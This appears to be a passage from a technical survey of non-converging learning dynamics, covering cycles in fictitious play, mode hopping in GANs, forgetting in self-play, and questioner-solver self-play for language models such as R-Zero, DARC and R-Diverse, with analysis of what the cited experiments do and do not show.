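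Between switches nobody changes moves, so each move's accumulated payoff rises or falls at a constant rate. The time until the next switch is the score gap between the player's current move and the next one, divided by the arrow's weight. A matrix can therefore convert the scores at one switch into the scores at the next, and multiplying the matrices for all the arrows gives one matrix for the whole lap. The cycle is stable if this matrix passes two checks:

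1. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is real, greater than 1 and strictly larger in size than all the others.
2. Starting from the scores in λ's eigenvector, the players make the listed moves in the listed order and spend a positive amount of time on each.

A cycle is stable here if a whole region of starting points follows it and ends up with the same long-run proportions. The eigenvalue λ is the ratio of each lap's duration to the previous lap's. For Shapley's game with payoffs of 0 and 1, it is g⁶, or about 9.9. The test's computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the length of the cycle.

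Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that a cycle is stable under fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. The replicator dynamic shifts probability smoothly, so such cycles are less likely to be just an artifact of players jumping to a best response.

Some cycles can be shown to be stable without calculating eigenvalues. If no arrow leaves a cycle, it attracts nearby play under the replicator dynamic, and if it also has more than four profiles, it is stable under fictitious play too. In Ganzfried's version of Shapley's game, for instance, the only arrow out of each profile on the cycle leads to the next profile on it. No arrow leaves Jordan's cycle either. The result depends only on how players rank the outcomes, so an analyst can use it with imprecise payoff estimates as long as the rankings are right.

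Cycles of four profiles are a special case. The simplest example is matching pennies, where one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. In this game the largest eigenvalue has size 1, so laps don't grow by a constant factor and the time averages converge to equilibrium. Ulrich Berger proved in 2005 that fictitious play converges in games where one player has two moves and the other has any number, apart from those with coincidental ties. Almost every path in these games ends at a fixed profile or in a four-profile cycle. But Krishna and Sjöström showed in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (1998) that, in general, play that repeats a cycle can't converge to an equilibrium in which both players mix more than two moves. Rock-paper-scissors between players who move in lockstep is an exception.

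The test checks a proposed cycle. It is still an open question how hard it is to find a stable cycle or to tell whether a game has one. Play that never settles may also follow no simple cycle. For example, the 2024 paper on repeated games plots play in a three-by-three game, and the path is much more complicated than Shapley's.

### Cycling players can earn more than at equilibrium

In Shapley's game, exactly one player scores in every round on the cycle, so the two together earn 1 point per round. At equilibrium they would average two-thirds of a point, because in a third of rounds neither player scores. On the cycle, each player's average score eventually oscillates between about 0.41 and 0.59, so both stay above the one-third they would get at equilibrium. In Jordan's game, two of the three players succeed in every round on the cycle, compared with an average of one and a half at equilibrium.

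The difference can be far larger. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite a result from *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, 2011) about a family of games that turned out to have the structure of Jordan's game. Ligett and Piliouras (2011) summarise the result as showing that natural learning rules with low regret converge to a cycle with the highest possible total payoff, which can be arbitrarily better than the best equilibrium even in games of a fixed size. Ostrovski and van Strien found that continuous-time fictitious play gives higher payoffs than equilibrium in many two-player games, sometimes at every moment and sometimes only on average. They also give conditions under which equilibrium gives the higher payoff.

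Stopping a cycle can therefore make the learners worse off. But strategies that earn high payoffs on a cycle can still be exploitable. In Shapley's game, both players earn more than their equilibrium payoff while the exploitability of their average strategies stays near 0.28.

### Convergence too slow to recognise

Robinson's theorem guarantees that the averages converge in zero-sum games, but the rate its proof implies is very slow. If the players have m and n moves, exploitability after t rounds is at most of order t<sup>−1/(m+n−2)</sup>. With ten moves each, the exponent is −1/18, so halving exploitability could take about 262,000 (2<sup>18</sup>) times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is t<sup>−1/2</sup> in every zero-sum game, as it is in rock-paper-scissors, so that halving exploitability would take only four times as many rounds.

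In 2014 Daskalakis and Pan disproved the strong form of the conjecture. In their game, each player picks one of n numbers, and the column player pays the row player 1 if the numbers match. Exploitability in this game can fall as slowly as t<sup>−1/n</sup>. But the game produces many ties, and convergence is this slow only if ties are repeatedly broken in the way that delays it most. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed in 2021 that the same game converges at Karlin's rate if ties are broken in a fixed order. Their result left open whether the conjecture holds in general for players who break ties in a fixed way.

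In *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) studied larger versions of rock-paper-scissors, with any number of moves arranged in a ring. Each move beats one neighbour and loses to the other, and the stakes can vary around the ring. They proved that if both players start identically, Karlin's rate holds for any way of breaking ties. The proof relies on the cycling, because rotating through the moves in order limits how quickly regret can build up.

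A month later, Wang disproved the weaker form too, with a game of ten moves per player that has no ties after the first round. Nine of the moves form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. By round t, play stays in one copy for about t<sup>2/3</sup> rounds before moving to the next, and the links between the copies undo earlier progress, so each stay starts almost from scratch. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the total that players could have gained grows like the square root of the number of rounds, so each stay adds about t<sup>1/3</sup>. After about t<sup>1/3</sup> stays, the total is about t<sup>2/3</sup>, and dividing by t gives an exploitability of order t<sup>−1/3</sup>.

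Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this in November 2026. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which exploitability falls like t<sup>−1/k</sup>, again with no ties after the first round. So no single power of t, however small, describes the worst case for all zero-sum games. Each game contains the previous one, plus extra moves that repeatedly send play back through long stretches of the smaller game. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

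| Game | Exploitability of the averages | Rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | t<sup>−1/2</sup> | 4 times as many |
| Wang's game, 10 moves | t<sup>−1/3</sup> | 8 times as many |
| Abernethy and colleagues, 20 moves | t<sup>−1/4</sup> | 16 times as many |
| Abernethy and colleagues, 76 moves | t<sup>−1/8</sup> | 256 times as many |
| Daskalakis and Pan, n moves, worst-case ties | t<sup>−1/n</sup> | 2<sup>n</sup> times as many |
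| Shapley's game, started on the cycle | stays near 0.28 | never halves |

The fourth and sixth rows could be hard to tell apart in a run of ordinary length. Even a run ten times as long would cut exploitability in the 76-move game by only about a quarter.

Abernethy and colleagues leave open which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate, and whether games without ties can be as slow for their size as the one Daskalakis and Pan used. Much of the slowness comes from playing in discrete rounds. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites a result by Christopher Harris that fictitious play in continuous time converges in zero-sum games at the much faster rate of 1/t.

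Fictitious play can be slower still in games of pure cooperation, where every player receives the same payoff. These are the simplest potential games, a class in which fictitious play converges. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) constructs a two-player example with n moves each. If the players start in one corner of the payoff table, they spiral inward, and the number of rounds before they first reach the centre grows faster than exponentially with n. Players who pick their first moves at random start in that corner with probability only 1/n², but the delay is so long that the average time to reach equilibrium is still exponential in n.

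## Generative adversarial networks that move from one mode to another

The two players in a GAN are neural networks, and they can cycle as each adapts to the other, just as players can in Shapley's game, where each chooses among three moves. The discriminator trains on real data mixed with the generator's current output and scores how real each sample looks. The generator trains on those scores. At equilibrium, the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator can't tell the two apart.

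Real data usually come in clusters, called modes. In a collection of handwritten digits, for example, the 3s form one mode and the 7s another. A good generator covers every mode in the right proportion. A generator that hops between modes covers only one or a few at a time, in a sequence like this:

1. The generator crowds onto the mode that currently scores best, say the 3s.
2. The discriminator now meets fake 3s in every batch and learns to reject them.
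3. The 7s now score better than the 3s, so the generator moves to the 7s.
4. With no fake 3s left in its training data, the discriminator forgets how to reject them while it learns to reject 7s. The 3s start to score well again.

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) explains why the generator first collapses towards one mode. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by putting all its output on the single point that the discriminator scores highest, so each ordinary update is a partial collapse towards that point. The paper compares the subsequent chase between the two networks to rock-paper-scissors.

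The term "mode collapse" often covers both cycling between modes and static collapse, in which the generator stays on too few modes. Samples from one checkpoint look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires samples from several checkpoints. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) describes collapsed generators that keep moving and can revisit old modes if training runs long enough. A generator can also stop moving without reaching an equilibrium. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) constructs games in which gradient learners settle at points where at least one player could still gain by changing its strategy.

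### A ring of eight clusters

Metz and colleagues produced the best-known picture of mode hopping by training a GAN on two-dimensional points drawn from eight Gaussian clusters, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 2. Each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.02, and neighbouring centres were about 1.5 apart, so the modes were separate. The generator had two hidden layers of 128 units, the discriminator had one hidden layer, and training alternated between the two networks. The generator rotated through the clusters without settling, and never put much of its output on more than one at a time.

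With unrolling, the program simulates K further discriminator updates before each generator update and computes the generator's loss against the resulting discriminator. The gradient also passes back through the simulated updates, so it includes how the discriminator would react to a change in the generator. The real discriminator then takes one ordinary step. With K = 10, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters and converged.

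The game f = xy suggests why this works. If x is the generator and y the discriminator, K simulated discriminator steps of size η turn y into y + Kηx. The generator then minimizes x(y + Kηx) = xy + Kηx², which is the original game plus a damping penalty on x. At η = 0.1 and K = 10, both eigenvalues of the continuous-time dynamics equal −1, so the circling disappears.

Leaving the discriminator's reaction out of the gradient halves the damping in this game. Metz and colleagues saw a similar ratio on the ring when they updated the generator five times for every discriminator update. Training then needed 5 unrolling steps with the reaction term and 10 without it. When the discriminator kept up with the generator, both versions needed 3.

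The computation needed for each training step grows linearly with K. Unrolling also helped most when the discriminator was weak. On images made of three stacked digits, which have 1,000 modes, a generator paired with a small discriminator covered about 31 modes without unrolling and 327 with ten unrolling steps. But Metz and colleagues found that networks of a reasonable size covered all 1,000 modes without unrolling.

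### The Dirac-GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces a GAN to one parameter per player. All the real data sit at 0, and the generator puts all its output at a point θ. The discriminator gives a point x the score ψx, where ψ is the slope. In the paper's convention, a lower score means "more real". The generator minimizes the loss f(ψθ) + f(0) and the discriminator maximizes it. If f(t) = t, the loss is ψθ, which is the game xy. The original GAN loss uses f(t) = −log(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>), whose slope at zero, f′(0), is 1/2.

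Suppose θ is positive. The discriminator raises ψ, which makes the generator's point look less real than the data and pushes θ down towards 0. But ψ keeps rising while θ is positive, so the slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data. The generator overshoots, and ψ starts to fall only once θ is negative. The same thing then happens with the signs reversed.

The Jacobian at the equilibrium has purely imaginary eigenvalues, ±f′(0)i, or ±i/2 for the original loss. In continuous time the players therefore circle at a constant distance from equilibrium, as in f = xy. Finite steps also have much the same effects as in that game. With the original loss, a small circle takes about 12.6 units of time. Giving the discriminator several updates per generator update doesn't pull the players toward equilibrium. Even a generator that starts on the data will leave it unless the slope ψ is also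 zero, because nothing pushes ψ back to zero.

A gradient penalty supplies that push. The version called R1 charges the discriminator γ/2 times the squared gradient of its score, averaged over real data. In the Dirac-GAN this is (γ/2)ψ², and the eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²).

Both real parts are negative for any positive γ, so the players converge if they start close enough and take small enough steps. With the original loss and γ = 0.1, they spiral inward and halve their distance from equilibrium about every 14 units of time, or a little over one lap. At γ = 1 they stop circling and converge fastest. At γ = 10 they don't circle either, but the penalty is so strong that the distance eventually halves only every 28 units.

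Mescheder and colleagues proved that R1 also gives local convergence in more general GANs, as does R2, which applies the same penalty to generated samples. The theorem applies only when the generator can reproduce the data exactly and the discriminator can detect any departure from it. It does not cover the start of training, when the networks are far from equilibrium.

The Dirac-GAN doesn't represent every unpenalized GAN. Nagarajan and Kolter showed earlier that, under suitable assumptions, training converges locally without a penalty when the real and generated distributions fill the space around them. Image distributions probably don't, since most combinations of pixels look like noise. With the widely used non-saturating loss, the generator directly maximizes the chance of its samples passing as real. This loss makes the Dirac-GAN converge in continuous time, but so slowly that a run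 of ordinary length could easily be mistaken for a cycle.

On image datasets, including one with 1,000 classes, Mescheder and colleagues found that training quickly led to mode collapse without a penalty but remained stable with the R1 penalty. This shows that the penalty helps, but not that it helps by stopping a rotation. They point out that no metric reliably detects non-convergence in high-dimensional problems. A later section describes attempts to detect rotation in trained GANs by measuring angles along the training path.

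### Whether the discriminator forgets

The Dirac-GAN's discriminator is a straight line, so it can't reject points on both sides of the data at once. Larger discriminators could, but they may lose this ability during training. In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) argue that each new version of the generator gives the discriminator a new classification task, and that learning it overwrites what the discriminator learned from earlier tasks.

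On their own ring of eight clusters, the generator also rotated indefinitely. At iteration 3,500, the discriminator classified fake points from iteration 3,000 as real. On handwritten digits, they had the discriminator score the same set of fake images repeatedly between iterations 10,000 and 200,000. Without a gradient penalty, each image's score varied as if at random. With a gradient penalty on points between real and fake images, the discriminator kept recognizing the old fakes.

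Those results show that forgetting and cycling occur together, but a discriminator facing a moving generator would have to change anyway. Thanh-Tung and Tran ran a more direct test on a Dirac-GAN whose discriminator had a hidden layer, so its score could peak at the real data. When the discriminator trained only on the current fake point, its score still sloped one way, and the players oscillated. Adding one old fake point from the other side of the data made the score peak at the real data and left only small fluctuations. So in this small example, restoring the lost information stopped most of the cycling.

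In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, researchers gave real images ten times as much weight in the discriminator's loss to stop it forgetting real images far from the current fakes. Over ten runs, the average Inception score, which rewards recognizable and varied images, rose from 2.05 to 3.38, and its standard deviation fell from 0.91 to 0.08. This fits the explanation that forgetting was causing the problem, though the extra weight could also have helped in other ways.

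Retraining the current discriminator on old samples is more effective than keeping old discriminators. On the ring, Metz and colleagues trained their generator against several past discriminators at once. Using the most recent ones made no visible difference to stability, and using ones spaced further apart made training less stable. The researchers suggest that the generator exploited regions where the frozen discriminators were inaccurate.

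Forgetting also depends on the network and the data. Thanh-Tung and Tran found less of it in a convolutional GAN trained on faces than in simpler networks trained on digits. The convolutional GAN produced recognizable pictures of faces, but the same design failed to converge on CIFAR-10. A GAN can also collapse without forgetting. With a weaker gradient penalty, their discriminator overfitted the training images, which left large regions where the generator got almost no gradient. Experiments on a two-dimensional ring show that mode hopping can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens in large image models.

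### R3GAN separates stability from coverage

After the 2016 to 2018 experiments above, *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) returned to the problem with R3GAN, a simplified modern GAN. Its loss, taken from earlier work, is relativistic, meaning the discriminator scores each fake sample relative to a real one. With a classic loss, the generator can do well by moving all its samples just past a single boundary between real and fake. Comparing pairs in effect keeps a boundary near every real sample, which makes it harder for the generator to ignore a mode.

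The relativistic loss removes bad resting points but doesn't guarantee that training reaches a good one. Huang and colleagues proved that without a penalty it can fail to converge when the data are concentrated at a point, as in the Dirac-GAN. With R1 or R2, it converges locally. They then tested the combinations on the stacked digits, with these results:

| Loss | Penalty | Modes covered, out of 1,000 |
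|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Relativistic | R1 only | training diverged |
| Classic | R1 only | training diverged |

The two penalties together made training stable, and the relativistic loss then gave full coverage. In the second row, training is stable but the generator still misses 307 modes, so removing instability doesn't prevent static collapse. The failures with R1 alone also show how limited a local theorem's guarantee is. Early in training, a penalty on real images hardly constrains the discriminator's behaviour on fakes, where its gradients exploded. Varying γ from 0.1 to 100 didn't help.

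Most of the improvement in image quality came from the architecture. Huang and colleagues measured quality on a dataset of faces using FID, a distance between the statistics of real and generated images, where lower is better. Removing the special features of StyleGAN2, an older model, raised FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and modern network components then lowered it to 7.05. They argue that the stable loss made these architectural changes possible. They had not tested the resulting model, R3GAN, on large text-to-image tasks.

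### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Many current image generators are diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many steps. Developers often use a discriminator to train a faster student that needs only one or a few steps, a process called adversarial distillation. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) surveys such methods for images and video. Several of these methods use remedies from the GAN literature. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) uses a relativistic discriminator. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a family of image and video models, adds noise to images before the discriminator scores them, which its developers found made training much more stable. Mescheder and colleagues had shown that such noise damps the Dirac-GAN much as a gradient penalty does.

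Researchers still report oscillation. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) used only an adversarial loss to train one-step students of large text-to-image models. Their discriminator receives a random mixing of features from a frozen vision network. Earlier methods draw this mixing once and keep it fixed. With a fixed mixing, FID improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse, while the gap between the discriminator's scores for real and generated images stayed large and almost constant.

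Li and colleagues attribute this to the two networks adapting to one particular view of the features. When they swapped in a new mixing at six checkpoints, the score gap fell from about 5 to about 0. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps made training much steadier and improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. A stronger gradient penalty brought it to 11.03. They write that redrawing improves the balance of the two-player game but doesn't settle it. However, a rising and falling FID does not prove mode hopping, because the images could keep changing without returning to an earlier state.

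Language models can also learn from a discriminator. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a student model learns from a teacher's written answers, with a discriminator's score as its reward. Training both the student and the discriminator on the teacher's answers beforehand was crucial for keeping them in balance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined a similar reward with automatic checks of correctness. They warn that a discriminator given raw text may pick up on length or formatting, which can destabilize training, so they show it only selected features.

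*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi et al., 2026) describes a problem very like the fourth step of mode hopping. If a student switches from false answers to unhelpful refusals, a discriminator trained only on the student's latest output gets little training in rejecting false answers, and the student may return to them. Over 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy at telling the teacher's answers from the student's fell below chance six times. When half of each discriminator batch came from earlier comparisons, it fell below chance once.

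That comparison comes from one pair of runs, and the students differed as well as the discriminators, so it doesn't isolate forgetting. There is broader evidence that replay improved the students. Across two student models with three pairs of runs each, scores from AI judges rose by an average of 1 to 2 percentage points. But the store of old comparisons covers only about 16 updates, so in a much longer cycle, old failures would drop out of the store before they recurred.

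Not every recent system shows such swings. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) distils a diffusion language model, and its discriminator's accuracy consistently stayed away from the extremes. That bodes well for the training signal but doesn't rule out cycling, because a discriminator that adapts as quickly as the generator changes could stay about equally accurate while the generator cycles.

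## Self-play that forgets how to beat older strategies

A game-playing program that trains only against its latest version can lose the ability to beat strategies it no longer faces, just as a GAN's discriminator can lose the ability to reject fakes it no longer sees. For example, a strategy game might have three openings, where an early attack beats a player who puts everything into the economy, a strong economy beats heavy defence, and heavy defence beats an early attack.

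Suppose the program starts out attacking early. Its copy does the same, so defending wins, and training moves the program towards defence. Once both copies defend, attacks disappear from the training games and building an economy wins. Defences now use resources without stopping any attacks, so training removes them. The economy is then undefended, so attacking early wins again.

A better program would scout its opponent and choose its opening based on what it finds. But while nobody attacks, knowing how to answer an attack doesn't help it win, and scouting puts it at a slight disadvantage in every game. Even without that disadvantage, updates that improve other parts of its play also change the network weights this skill depends on. The program loses no games that would reveal the damage, so the skill can decay until attacks return.

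Losing to an older strategy doesn't always mean the learner has forgotten how to beat it. In some games no strategy does well against all the others, so the learner has to give up one advantage to gain another.

### A game where every gain costs something

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, in which each agent is a point on a disc. An agent at (v₁, v₂) scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against an agent at (w₁, w₂). An agent beats any other that is less than half a turn counterclockwise from it, so three agents spaced a third of a turn apart beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

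In self-play, the program takes a small step to improve its score against a frozen copy of itself at w. The gradient is (w₂, −w₁), which is perpendicular to the line from the centre to w. Each update therefore moves the program clockwise around the disc, much as gradient steps moved the two learners around the origin in f = xy.

If the program stays at the same distance from the centre, its score against a checkpoint saved at the start rises for a quarter of a turn, falls back to zero at half a turn, and then stays negative until the program is back where it began, even though every update beats the version before it. A better memory wouldn't help, because every agent's wins in this game are balanced by losses. The safest position is the centre, which ties with everyone, but the gradient never points there.

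Balduzzi and colleagues also tested self-play on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide 10 coins among three areas, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. In this game, (5,5,0) beats (3,3,4), which beats (6,1,3), which beats (5,5,0). The researchers compared training methods by having each play the best mixture of the agents it had produced. Self-play came last when it could use only its final agent. When it could use every agent from the run, it slightly outperformed two of the three other methods, so it had found useful strategies and later abandoned them. In a second allocation game, using every agent narrowed the gap, but self-play still came last.

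### Why middling players cycle most

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed picturing a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents how much cycling there is among strategies of that skill. The top is narrow at both ends because the strongest strategies beat or draw with nearly everything and the weakest lose to nearly everything, so both have little of the mix of wins and losses that a cycle needs. It is wider in the middle, where there are many ways to beat some opponents and lose to others.

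The paper includes a theorem about how long cycles can be. Suppose each player can make n yes-or-no choices early in a game while both winning and losing remain possible. Players can use those choices to signal which of 2ⁿ strategies they are following. Each pair of strategies can then follow a prearranged list of who should win, with the other player losing on purpose. Ten such choices are enough for a cycle of 1,024 strategies. But a strategy that deliberately loses games it could have won is not among the strongest, so the theorem doesn't show that the strongest strategies form such long cycles.

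To test this picture, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled strategies from nine games, including versions of tic-tac-toe, Go and StarCraft II, and sorted each game's strategies into layers. The top layer contained the strategies used in the equilibrium of the full sample. They then removed those strategies and repeated the process to find each lower layer. Most games had small layers at the top and bottom and large ones in between. In training experiments, plain self-play converged in a purely transitive game, while the disc game always produced cycles. In games between those extremes, cycling stopped once the population of training partners was large enough.

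One NeurIPS reviewer of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) asked whether random results would produce the same bell-shaped pattern. If a coin toss decided each pairing among 100 strategies, about 95 of them would beat between 40% and 60% of the others. The bell shape alone is therefore weak evidence of real skill, and a wide spread between the strongest and weakest strategies would be better evidence. The reviewer also thought the theorem would apply to almost any game with many moves, even one with random payoffs, and asked for tests on such games. Another reviewer noted that the curve seemed to fit well for Quoridor on a four-by-four board but poorly for AlphaStar's StarCraft agents.

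Incomplete sampling can also hide cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members are missing. If the sample has rock and paper but no scissors, paper looks better in every way. Some of the narrowness at the top could therefore come from leaving strategies out of the sample. For instance, strong Go programs have lost to adversaries trained specifically to beat them, as a later section describes.

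*JiangJun* (2023), which describes a program for Chinese chess, analyses more than 10,000 human games from an online platform and finds that non-transitivity is greatest at intermediate playing strength. It also reports a non-transitive set among the checkpoints of a program trained by self-play, so even a game that rewards skill as much as chess does can produce cycles during training.

If the picture is right, a program that starts from human games or uses search begins higher up, where there are fewer cycles to get caught in. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that such programs need less elaborate sets of opponents. One NeurIPS reviewer found this idea fascinating but noted that it still needed an empirical test.

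### Which past versions to practise against

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, by Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, compares five ways of choosing training opponents in two games, Connect Four and a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which players remember the last three rounds. For each method, the researchers saved 100 checkpoints in rock-paper-scissors and 60 in Connect Four, then played the checkpoints from each run against one another.

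| Training opponents | Rock-paper-scissors | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | Beats the version just before it, but alternates between winning and losing further back | Beats earlier versions 53% of the time on average |
| All past versions, with recent ones much likelier | Similar cycling | Similar slow progress |
| Newer half of past versions | Beats most of that half, but loses to versions just older | Same weakness |
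| All past versions, equally likely | Beats most earlier versions | Beats most earlier versions |
| Equilibrium mixture of a selected pool | Mostly improves, but versions after the 37th lose to versions 20 to 26 | Newest version usually ranks highest |

The third row is the clearest evidence of forgetting, because the learner's weakness starts with the opponents just outside its training set. The researchers were surprised by this in Connect Four, where skill matters much more than style. They suggest that either Connect Four itself has a cyclic part or the neural network introduces one. A network that loses old skills as it learns new ones would fit the second explanation.

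In Connect Four, self-play against the latest version showed little cycling, as one would expect in a largely transitive game. The 53% win rate is averaged over about 53,000 games, so luck in individual games can't explain why it is above the 50% that would indicate no progress. A different training run might still give a different figure, and Hernandez and colleagues show only one run per scheme, which they describe as representative. Each pair of checkpoints played only 30 games, so a win rate near 50% for a single pair has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

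Training against the whole history avoided cycles in both games, but it favours the oldest opponents, which have had the most chances to be drawn. In rock-paper-scissors, when each scheme could field a mixture of its checkpoints, training against only the latest version did better than training against the whole history. The researchers suggest that cycling quickly produced rock, paper and scissors players, which together are enough for an equilibrium. As in Blotto, earlier checkpoints had useful strategies that were missing from the last one.

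A learner can change its style of play without forgetting how to beat older strategies. In separate runs, learners that trained against their whole history moved from rock-heavy to paper-heavy play. Telling whether such a learner has lost the ability to beat older strategies requires measuring its win rates against old checkpoints.

### Language models that write their own questions

Language model training often relies on comparisons between pairs of answers, and these comparisons can be non-transitive too. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't represent this cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Balduzzi's decomposition to add a cyclic part to the score. On one benchmark, this improved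 a small model's results by only 1.23%, which suggests that a single ranking already captured most of the preferences tested.

Another form of self-play has one copy of a model write questions and another answer them. In R-Zero, a system published in 2025, the questioner trains against a frozen solver, and then the solver trains on the new questions. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. The questioner's reward is highest when half the solver's answers agree, and it falls as more of them agree. This is meant to keep the questions at the limit of the solver's ability, which changes as the solver learns.

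Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, show with a toy model how this can mislead the questioner. A solver with ability φ answers a question of difficulty τ correctly with probability

p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(φ−τ)</sup>).

The questioner's reward is −|p − ½|, so it does best when τ = φ. Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the questions have difficulty 0.3. The solver gets 43% right, so the questioner lowers the difficulty to 0.2, which would raise the success rate to 45%. Then the solver's ability rises to 1. It now gets 69% of the easier questions right, but would have gotten 67% of the original ones right. The questioner followed its gradient correctly but ended up further from 50% than if it had left the difficulty at 0.3.

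Fan and colleagues proved that this reversal happens whenever the questions' difficulty lies between the solver's old and new ability, provided the questioner's step is small enough. The theorem covers a single round. To see what happens over many rounds, suppose each side takes steps of a fixed size and the solver always improves. If the questioner's steps are smaller than the solver's, its questions eventually become too easy and stay that way, so the gradient never reverses again. If the questioner's steps are larger, the questions get harder until they overshoot, get easier for one round, and then get harder again. Difficulty zigzags around a rising trend instead of cycling, because the solver never returns to its old ability.

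Fan and colleagues then reran R-Zero and tested the solver from each round on the questions from each round, with DeepSeek-3.2 supplying the correct answers. In a stable run, later questions should be harder for any given solver, and later solvers should do better on any given questions. Neither pattern held consistently. The third questioner's questions were harder, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. When questioners and solvers from corresponding rounds were paired, accuracy averaged about 0.44 and showed no trend towards 0.5.

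This shows that difficulty went up and down, but it is weak evidence of a cycle. Four questioners with difficulties in random order would show the same harder-easier-harder pattern about one time in five, and easier questions don't have to resemble earlier ones. The 0.44 is also ambiguous, because R-Zero rewards 50% agreement rather than 50% accuracy. When the solver's most common answer is wrong, a question can meet the agreement target exactly and still produce low accuracy.

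DARC stops the questioner from reacting to the solver as it learns. The questioner gets a document and a target difficulty, and a fixed model measures how hard its questions are. DARC then freezes the questioner and trains the solver on its questions, from easy to hard. A copy of the solver that has the source document produces the answer key by majority vote among its own answers, while the copy in training gets only the question.

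Across three base models and nine benchmarks, DARC raised the average score by 10.9 points over the untrained models, and it outperformed R-Zero. Freezing the questioner removes the feedback by design, but it also prevents the questioner from adjusting to what the solver has learned. The higher scores don't show how much harm the feedback was doing, because DARC also gave the system documents and better answer keys.

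### Whether repeated questions mean cycling

Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero suffers from "cross-iteration mode cycling", in which the questioner returns to kinds of question it has used before. R-Zero penalises questions that share too much wording with others in the same batch, but it keeps no record of earlier batches. The questioner can therefore avoid the penalty by reusing questions from earlier batches, or by rewording the same problem, such as changing a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels.

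To measure repetition, the researchers had a coding model turn each question into a short program that solves it, with names such as "apples" replaced by neutral variables. A second model converted the programs into vectors, so that questions with similar solutions were close together. GPT-4o then judged whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three closest earlier questions. In R-Zero, the share of questions judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84% over the run.

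The remedy has two parts. A memory bank stores the vectors of past questions, and the questioner pays a penalty for coming too close to any one of them or to the collection as a whole. The penalty within each batch also compares solutions instead of wording. In addition, old questions make up 30% of the solver's training data, to keep it from forgetting. With these changes, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. The average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were:

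| Base model | Method | Untrained | 3 iterations | 5 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

The smaller model lost almost all of its gains under R-Zero and kept improving under R-Diverse. The remedy worked, but that doesn't establish that R-Zero had been cycling. New questions would also resemble old ones if the questioner had simply settled on a few kinds of question. Cycling requires the questioner to leave a topic and then return to it, and 71% of questions were already duplicates at the first measurement. The record of past questions also grows with every iteration, which makes a close match easier to find even if the questioner keeps producing the same mix of questions.

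Other measurements suggest narrowing. R-Zero's questions became more alike within each iteration, and the questioner's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, stayed low. Li and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time on the smaller model. Without the memory bank and the replay of old questions, it still scored 49.6, compared with R-Zero's 42.9 after five iterations. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without any record of earlier iterations, as expected if the main problem was too little variety within each iteration. But the memory added 3 points, so some recycling across iterations may also have mattered.

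Five iterations are also very few for finding a cycle. If the questioner repeated itself every three iterations, the run would contain less than two full cycles. A better test would compare the last iteration's questions with those from each earlier iteration separately. The closest match should be an older iteration if the questioner is cycling, and usually the second-to-last if it is narrowing.

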